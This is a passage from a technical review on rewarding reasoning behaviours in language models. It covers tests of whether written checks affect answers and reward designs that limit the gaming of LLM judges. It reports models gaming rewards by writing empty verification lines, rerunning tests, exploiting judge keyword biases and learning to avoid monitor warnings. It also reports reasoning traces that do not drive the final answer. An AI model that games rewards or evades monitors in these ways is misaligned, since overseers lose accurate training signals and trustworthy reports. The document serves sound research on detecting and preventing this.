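It also helps to find where in the trace a gain appears. The models that Kang and colleagues trained on the most reflective traces scored roughly 4 points higher than those trained on the least reflective. They also wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per rollout, but this extra reflection directly accounted for only 0.3 points of the lead. Even a gain at equal length does not prove that the checks improved, since the same training may have improved the calculations.

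Transfer tests use problems on which the behaviour was never rewarded, such as the eleven new tasks used by Salimi and colleagues. How often the model checks its work on these problems is weak evidence of learning, because an empty phrase could transfer as easily as a useful habit. Higher accuracy is better evidence, and a higher correction rate is better still. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because a model may have learned to check arithmetic properly and still be unable to check a crossword clue.

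### Deleting or altering a check

None of these tests changes the check, so they cannot show whether the answer depends on it. Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks while models were solving mathematics problems. A small classifier detected sentences that began a recheck, and a program inserted a statement that the result needed no further checking. In one condition, they suppressed every recheck they detected. In another, they looked up the 30 most similar checks from earlier traces and suppressed the new one only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary.

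| Average accuracy | No suppression | All rechecks | Only those predicted to be unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% |

Suppressing every recheck lowered each model's score by between 1.4 and 2.5 points, so the checks were helping. Selective suppression saved 70% to 75% as many tokens as full suppression, yet two models scored slightly higher than with no suppression and the third lost 0.9 points. Differences of less than a point may be noise, but most of the benefit evidently came from a minority of the checks.

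The wording of the inserted sentence mattered. After a mild sentence such as "No need to check", a model sometimes started checking again immediately.

Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, which lowered its score by 3.8 points. Stopping there removes later changes of approach as well as checks, which may be why the drop was larger than the other group found, though the two groups also used different settings.

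Deletion has a blind spot. If the earlier work was right, removing even an excellent check leaves the answer unchanged. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by altering the earlier work too. They make small random changes to the numbers in a step, have the model answer immediately, and measure how much its confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

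$$\text{score} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|}{2}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 98% confident in its answer after a sound trace, and 96% confident if someone alters the check at the end. If someone alters the earlier steps, its confidence is 70% when the check is still correct and 10% when the check is altered too. The score is the average of the two drops in confidence, (0.02 + 0.60)/2 = 0.31. The first drop alone would make the check look useless, even though the check could correct for an earlier error.

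Many steps had almost no effect in either comparison. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks.

In some traces the model wrote a correct check and then ignored it, following the altered steps to a wrong answer. The researchers could make models use such checks by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activations while the models processed the check. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The check therefore contained usable information that the model had not used, and a judge could not tell this from reading the trace.

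The score ignores the direction of the change, so a check that misleads the model can score as high as one that helps it. The method also works by altering numbers, so it suits mathematics better than verbal arguments.

Lee and colleagues found a similar gap between what a trace appears to do and what the model uses. They used an existing measure of influence, which hides one step from the model and records how much its predictions for a later step change. In QwQ-32B's traces on competition mathematics, this measure was hardly better than always picking the nearest steps at predicting the written links between steps, such as the link between a result and its check. Influence is difficult to measure between steps that are far apart, so some of the mismatch may come from the measure itself.

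### Adding reconsideration

Researchers can also make a model reconsider when it would not have done so. The mathematics traces of the small Qwen model that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained were right 14.4% of the time if the model changed strategy partway through and 32.7% of the time if it did not. That comparison makes changes of strategy look harmful. But when the researchers ran the model again with an added instruction to reconsider, its accuracy went up. Their counts of changed answers also give both rates:

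| Problems | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50,574 (23%) | 23,500 (23%) | 32.2% to 40.6% |
| Cryptic crosswords | 5,380 (7%) | 5,004 (62%) | 9.7% to 10.2% |

In mathematics, the model was as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Accuracy rose only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates of spoiling and correcting answers, a model that started with more than about half its answers right would have lost accuracy. On the crosswords, accuracy barely changed even though the model changed most of its right answers.

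Guo and colleagues took puzzles on which a model had a wrong answer and had just noted a conflict. They then had the model continue either with its previous reasoning or with only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict. Without its previous reasoning, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept the wrong answer in 25.0% of 60 cases instead of 56.7%, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 9.1% of 44 cases instead of 47.7%. But the share of answers corrected rose only from 10.0% to 18.3% for Plus (five more answers) and from 11.4% to 15.9% for Max (two more). Usually the models replaced one wrong answer with another, which a judge could fairly label as backtracking even though it corrects nothing.

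Removing the earlier reasoning also led to more errors on puzzles the model had answered correctly, so testing only on puzzles it got wrong would make the intervention seem better than it was.

### Whether the answer depends on the trace at all

If a model settles on its answer before it starts writing, no check in the trace can help. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu and colleagues used early answering to measure this for whole traces. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer when it has to answer after token *k* of a trace of *T* tokens. The causal importance of reasoning, or CIR, is the average distance between these probabilities and the one after the full trace:

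$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the two probabilities are equal. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 if one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is about what an outside reader can get from the trace. They removed the final answer from the trace and had GPT-4o-mini work out an answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if not. A trace with missing steps can still score 1, so a low SR is more informative than a high one.

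They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise. CIR fell on 19 of these tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations that led to the answer. On a matrix rearrangement task, its accuracy rose while its traces shrank to vague plans.

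Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, using traces in which OpenAI's o3-mini explained each step as if to a student. They tested this on eight tasks where both CIR and SR had ended near zero. Reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning left CIR at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 traces, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, and 512 traces raised SR to about 0.75. Accuracy finished at roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from the solution methods in o3-mini's explanations rather than from greater reliance on the trace.

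The other remedy, which needed no expert traces, was to add either CIR or SR to the outcome reward with a weight of 1. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too. A policy could raise SR just by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also measured SR after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and found that it had still improved. Accuracy stayed about the same, which shows that a reward on reasoning can make a model rely more on what it writes without helping it get more answers right.

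CIR is also a poor measure of checking. Suppose a model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0 for the first 80 tokens of a 100-token trace and 1 after that. Its CIR is 0.8. If the model then spends another 100 tokens on a careful check that finds nothing wrong, its CIR falls to 0.4. A reward for CIR would therefore discourage final checks, including good ones.

More generally, rewarding how a trace reads can make it a poorer record of how the model reached its answer.

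### Could an empty check help anyway?

A defender of rewarding written checks could argue that a check may be useful even if its content doesn't affect the answer. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing "let me verify this" gives it more computation before it answers. A test that only changes the numbers in the check would miss any such benefit.

The higher accuracy after d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's instruction to reconsider is consistent with the view that extra tokens help by adding computation, regardless of their content, because the second attempt gave the model more computation as well as a new instruction. Most of the other evidence does not fit this view. Priming Llama with placeholder tokens did little in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, although that result concerns what a model learns from, not what helps it while solving a problem. When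 Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks selectively, they removed most of the computation that full suppression removed, but accuracy fell much less. If the tokens helped only by adding computation, accuracy should have fallen roughly in proportion to the computation removed.

Zhao and colleagues removed steps from finished traces and had the model answer again. On MATH, Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. The deleted steps may already have helped the model write the ones that remained, but the researchers' next experiment largely addresses this possibility. They fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces with the low-scoring half of the steps removed, so that it learned not to write such steps. Its MATH solutions shrank from 732 tokens to 488, and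 its accuracy stayed at 88%. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, its solutions also became shorter and its accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without a trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these models did as well as those that wrote out their reasoning, and were about 5 points more accurate on average, so the extra computation brought no visible benefit where the answer did not depend on the trace. On tasks where either measure ended high, the models that wrote out their reasoning were ahead by 18 points.

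These results do not rule out that idle checks help slightly on some problems by giving the model more computation. A direct test would replace each idle check with meaningless text of the same length while the model is still working. If accuracy did not fall, the benefit would come from the extra tokens, and a judge would have no reason to prefer tokens that look like verification.

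## Which reward designs limit gaming, and what do they cost?

Tests like these detect gaming only after training has produced it. A designer can also try to prevent it by limiting when and how much the judge's score counts, or by leaving the score out of the reward entirely. Each restriction removes some of the training signal that made the judge attractive.

### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

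The gate that Fan and colleagues first called Posterior-GRPO rewards reasoning only when a program passes all its tests. A separate reward model scores the reasoning. Its training data came from a larger Qwen model, which wrote reasoning for a problem and then produced better and worse versions, for instance by removing a redundant step or inserting a factual error. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

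The reward model ranked the sound version higher in only 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. Its selection error, about 0.37, is higher than that of all but one of the flawed rewards that Arunkumar and colleagues tested.

It still helped when combined with the gate. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% after training on test results alone. It also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on one of them, LiveCodeBench, so extra length does not explain the gain there. The evidence from mathematics is weaker. The average over three benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 51.5%, but the MATH-500 score did not change and the gain on AIME was two problems out of 30.

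When the researchers added the same score to the reward without a gate, the score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the score by the share of tests passed, did better than plain addition but worse than the strict gate.

Under both alternatives, a wrong program could not outscore a right one with the same formatting, since the reasoning score was worth at most 1 and passing the tests was worth 1. This was not enough to prevent gaming, probably because the reward model's score alone determined which rollouts were reinforced in groups where every program failed. The strict gate gives those groups no reward signal.

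The main drawback of a strict gate is that a reward for good checking teaches the model nothing on problems it fails in every rollout. *VeriGate* found that after one pass of outcome-only training, a small Qwen model still failed in every rollout on 39.9% of MATH problems and 78.2% of problems in a harder collection. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 39.3% and 77.5%.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes the same trade-off. Gating an agent's behavioural rewards behind correctness stopped the gaming, and the lessons recommend adding a gate instead of adjusting the weights. But the gate worked because the correctness measure gave partial credit, so a meaningful share of rollouts passed it. For harder tasks, the lessons suggest fine-tuning first, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. Partial credit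 has its own risk. In the programming experiment, the softer gate also rewarded reasoning behind programs that failed some of their tests.

Giving the verification bonus only when the final answer is correct keeps a policy from earning it with wrong answers, but does not ensure that the checks are useful. Once a policy can solve a problem, it can add "Check: correct" to a right answer and collect whatever bonus the judge gives that line, even if the check did not contribute to the answer.

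### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* uses its process reward model only where the other gate is silent, in groups whose answers are all wrong. Each step there receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here *r<sub>i,k</sub>* is the score of step *k* in rollout *i*, which has *S<sub>i</sub>* steps. The method then subtracts the group mean of these sums and divides by their standard deviation. A step can therefore earn credit for making good later steps possible.

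The paper proves that the advantages stay the same if every sum for a problem rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor. A trick that raises all the sums equally therefore earns nothing. But a new trick usually appears in only some rollouts, and those would still gain an advantage. The sum also favours extra steps. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a four-step solution receives 2 and the first step of an eight-step solution receives 4.

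These are the small model's average results on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of the step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| *VeriGate*'s sums without the gate | 21.7% |
| *VeriGate* | 27.8% |

The gate matters more here than how the scores are combined. The full method beats rewarding correct answers alone by a modest three points, and about two-thirds of that lead comes from a single benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the lead was 1.6 points, and training on step scores alone did little damage.

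The paper also tracked both kinds of reward on problems that the small model had always failed. Training on step scores alone raised those scores quickly while correctness stayed nearly flat. The flat line by itself proves little, because correctness stayed close to zero on these problems under every method. A second process reward model, which was not part of the training, gives better evidence:

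| Trained on | Score from the training model | Score from the second model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores alone | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| *VeriGate* | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The policy trained on step scores alone had learned to get high scores from one model but not the other. *VeriGate*'s policy scored higher with the second model but did not solve more of the problems.

The design also relies on step scores where they are least reliable. The gate opens mainly on hard problems, but the scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 and much less well on two harder collections. Flawed scores can still be better than none. When the researchers trained the small model only on MATH problems it had always failed, it later solved 20.0% of MATH-500 with outcome rewards, 35.0% with *VeriGate* and 36.4% with step scores alone. When they trained it on the full set of MATH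 problems with step scores alone, it solved 14.2%, so the harm from those scores depends on the training problems in a way the paper does not explain.

### Caps and penalties

Wang and colleagues cap the stage reward for their software agents at half the outcome reward. They use the stage reward only when every attempt in a group fails or at least 75% succeed, because outcome rewards give a less stable signal in those groups. *BoT-GRPO* similarly recommends that step rewards be bounded, correlate with success and count for less than the reward for the whole output.

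The cap limits the judge's influence only in groups where most attempts succeed and some fail. When every attempt in a group fails, or every one succeeds, and no penalties apply, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on the stage reward, just as it cancels λ.

The evidence is clearer for the penalties, which are meant to stop an agent from rerunning a test just to satisfy the judge. They apply to the third consecutive run of a command and to commands that only wait, exit, or print fixed text.

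To test the penalties, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for 30 steps with and without them. They then measured how many of 500 real software issues it could resolve:

| Version | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% |
| Trained without penalties | 49.4% |
| Trained with penalties | 56.0% |

Without the penalties, repeated commands became 66.8% more common than before training, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than the version trained with penalties. With the penalties, this repetition almost disappeared. The result resembles a verification reward that teaches empty checks, since rerunning a test is one way to check a repair. The policy still improved, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Counting repeated commands after outcome-only training would help show how much of the repetition the judged reward caused.

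The rules detected almost no gaming, but they cover only certain patterns. For example, an agent that alternated between two unnecessary tests would not break the rule against consecutive repetition. The ablations removed neither the cap nor the restriction to certain groups, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The whole system takes a lot of computation. Training on 64 high-end processors took 160 hours for the smaller model and 240 hours for the larger. Language models also had to write the conditions for each stage, divide every attempt into stages and judge the conditions that a program could not check. Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, combines the resulting judgements reliably, but it cannot correct a mistaken one.

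*AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit for agents, uses a simpler cap. If an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved, a rule limits the judge's score to 0.2. This prevents high scores for answers unrelated to their sources, but a policy could presumably escape the limit by copying a few words from the documents.

### Checking claims with a program

A program can sometimes replace the judge. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call this verifiable process supervision and tested it mainly on chess. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 artificial traces in a fixed format. Each trace covers several moves and includes claims such as whether a move captures a piece and how likely it is to lead to a win. Because the format is fixed, a program can extract the claims by their position in the text and check them against the rules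 or a chess engine's analysis.

The reward adds the scores for these claims to the score for the chosen move, with more weight on the kinds of claim the model gets wrong most often. The control models had the same fine-tuning but were rewarded only for the move and the format.

| Model and reward | Best move chosen | Average error in win rate | Conclusion matches the model's own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
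| Qwen3-8B, outcome only | 53.4% | 0.45 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, with checked claims | 53.6% | 0.22 | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome only | 54.1% | 0.73 | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with checked claims | 54.5% | 0.29 | 98.5% |

The traces became far more accurate and consistent, but the choice of move barely improved. Similarly, on GSM8K, the share of written calculations that were correct rose from 65.8% to 90.5%, while final accuracy only went from 76.0% to 76.3%. More accurate traces are worthwhile if people need to rely on them, but they give little reason to expect better answers.

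Subgoals are also checkable when their correct values are known. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Milestones over Outcome*, used a program to generate geometry problems with formal proofs and turned each proof step into a numerical question. A proof that two lines are equally long, for example, becomes a question about their ratio, with the answer 1. They trained two models on only 256 problems and compared three rewards. The table gives average accuracy on ten other benchmarks:

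| Reward | 7-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Final answer | 39.6% | 37.7% |
| All subgoals correct | 40.4% | 36.3% |
| Share of subgoals correct | 44.8% | 39.9% |

Rewarding the share of correct subgoals worked best for both models. Five of the thirteen published results for the final-answer reward are identical for the two models, which suggests a copying error and makes the comparison with that reward less certain. But in a separate experiment, hiding more subgoals during training also lowered average accuracy, from 37.0% with all of them to 33.5% with only the final answer.

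With partial credit, a model can earn reward for a solution that contains mistakes. On new problems of the same kind, the larger model got 87.7% of the subgoals right but completed only 15.2% of the problems without an error. The problems also supplied the subgoals, so the reward taught the models how to reach them but not how to choose them.

Countdown is small enough for a program to try every combination of numbers, so it could check something about all four of the original behaviours:

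| Behaviour | What a program could check in Countdown |
|---|---|
| Verification | Whether the verdict is right under every rule |
| Backtracking | Whether the abandoned start could still have reached the target |
| Subgoal setting | Whether the available numbers can make the intermediate target |
| Backward chaining | Whether the intermediate target would lead to the final one |

To check verification, the program has to test the whole verdict, because testing only the arithmetic would not reveal that 25 + 3 + 4 = 32 leaves out the 30. Outside small puzzles, verification is the easiest of the four to check, at least when it involves a calculation or a known value. Backtracking is probably the hardest, because showing that an approach cannot work may be as difficult as solving the problem.

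Such a program also can't easily determine whether a true check was useful. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a policy can raise it by adding easy ones, much as Rahman and colleagues' policy split simple arithmetic into ever smaller steps. Finding the claims in the text also requires either a fixed format or a language model to extract them.

### Auditing the judge before training

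When no program can do the judge's job, designers can at least test the judge before using it. But the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* concludes that a reward model's accuracy on labelled examples may not predict how useful it is in training, and that many reward models do worse on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels or formats.

An audit of a verification judge should measure its selection error on the policy's own traces, comparing only traces whose answers are both right or both wrong. It should also measure the exposure of each kind of empty check.

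A small random sample can easily miss a dangerous pattern. In the main experiments of Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited only patterns that the judge would reward at least 1.92 times per training step. With 256 responses per step, that is one response in about 133. The chance that a sample of 100 responses contains none is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1.92}{256}\right)^{100} \approx 0.47$$

A sample of 400 would reduce this to about 5%. It takes less work to write suspicious examples and see which ones the judge accepts, as those researchers did with 14 patterns, but this finds only weaknesses someone has thought of.

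People can also fit a judge too closely to the sample used to audit it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed exactly with human labels on 80% of a small sample of software projects, but agreement on the full set was 51.9%. Results for one judge also may not carry over to another. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses judges that rate responses from 0 to 10 for signs of gaming. It sets a separate threshold for each judge on each kind of task because judges use different parts of the scale.

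Even a careful audit describes the judge's behaviour on text from a policy that training is about to change. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem by writing the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where *B* is the effect of the judge's biases on a response and *ε* is random error. Gaming occurs when training raises the average of *B*. An audit beforehand can find that this average is small, but it cannot measure how far training will raise it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an automatic optimiser found that the judge favoured certain keywords and rewrote the prompt under test so that every explanation began with a standard paragraph full of them. A sample of ordinary explanations might not have contained a single paragraph like that.

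Audits need repeating during training, especially on the highest-scoring traces. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model check 5,912 stage rewards from their training data, and it found 4.84% of them wrong, most often because the judge had seen only part of a long attempt. That error rate is reassuring, but it does not show whether the errors favour a pattern that the policy could learn to produce.

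*AgentTune* also picks the judge's prompt at random for each call, so that a policy cannot adapt to one wording. This should help against tricks that depend on a particular prompt, but it would probably have done little against the persuasive essays in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which kept their high scores when the researchers changed the prompt.

### Keeping the judge out of the reward

A judge can monitor training or evaluate the finished model instead of supplying rewards. *AgentTune* recommends its judge mainly for evaluation because calling a judge for every rollout slows training considerably and adds little signal. If the judge's score never affects training, the policy has no incentive to exploit it. But a monitor can only detect that the policy's checks have become empty, not train the policy to check better. If the monitor's warnings start to reduce the reward, the policy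 can learn to avoid triggering them.

The judge can also select training examples. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, used one this way to train agents that answer questions by searching the web. To decide which behaviours to look for, they had a language model compare successful searches by Gemini 2.5 Flash with failed searches by a small Qwen model on the same 500 questions. It identified four: verifying information across sources, assessing the authority of sources, adapting the search, and recovering from errors.

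They then collected ten attempts by Gemini at each question in a larger set. A language model selected the attempts that showed all four habits, and small Qwen and Llama models learned to imitate them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward depended only on the final answer. A language model still judged this answer against a reference, but it did not score the habits.

Compared with reinforcement learning alone, this priming improved results by a relative 37.2% on three web benchmarks and 6.2% on seven sets of questions that require combining facts. It also beat priming on attempts chosen for their correct answers, so the benefit does not come only from imitating a stronger model. Priming on attempts with all four habits worked about equally well whether their answers were right or wrong, as in the Stanford experiments on Countdown.

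The data on web questions suggest why choosing by correctness may be worse:

| Examples chosen | Show recovery from an error | Correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 36.2% | 40.0% | 4.6 |
| For a correct answer | 28.0% | 100% | 3.9 |
| For all four habits | 100% | 49.8% | 6.8 |

An attempt that goes smoothly has no error to recover from, so selecting attempts with correct answers removes some examples of recovery. The attempts chosen for their habits were also much longer. Although each set contained about 20,000 steps in total, the longer attempts may have taught the models to persist, whether or not the four habits mattered.

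A judge's mistakes do less harm in this role because it labels a fixed set of attempts by a model that is not learning from its verdicts. A wrong label adds a poor example but does not cause the model to produce more like it. Later training on final answers can also weaken unhelpful habits.

The drawback is that this approach depends on a stronger model that already has the habits, and on how the judge defines them. Jin and colleagues also gave their models only examples in which the agent made a mistake and recovered, so none of the examples showed when a search was going well enough to need no correction.
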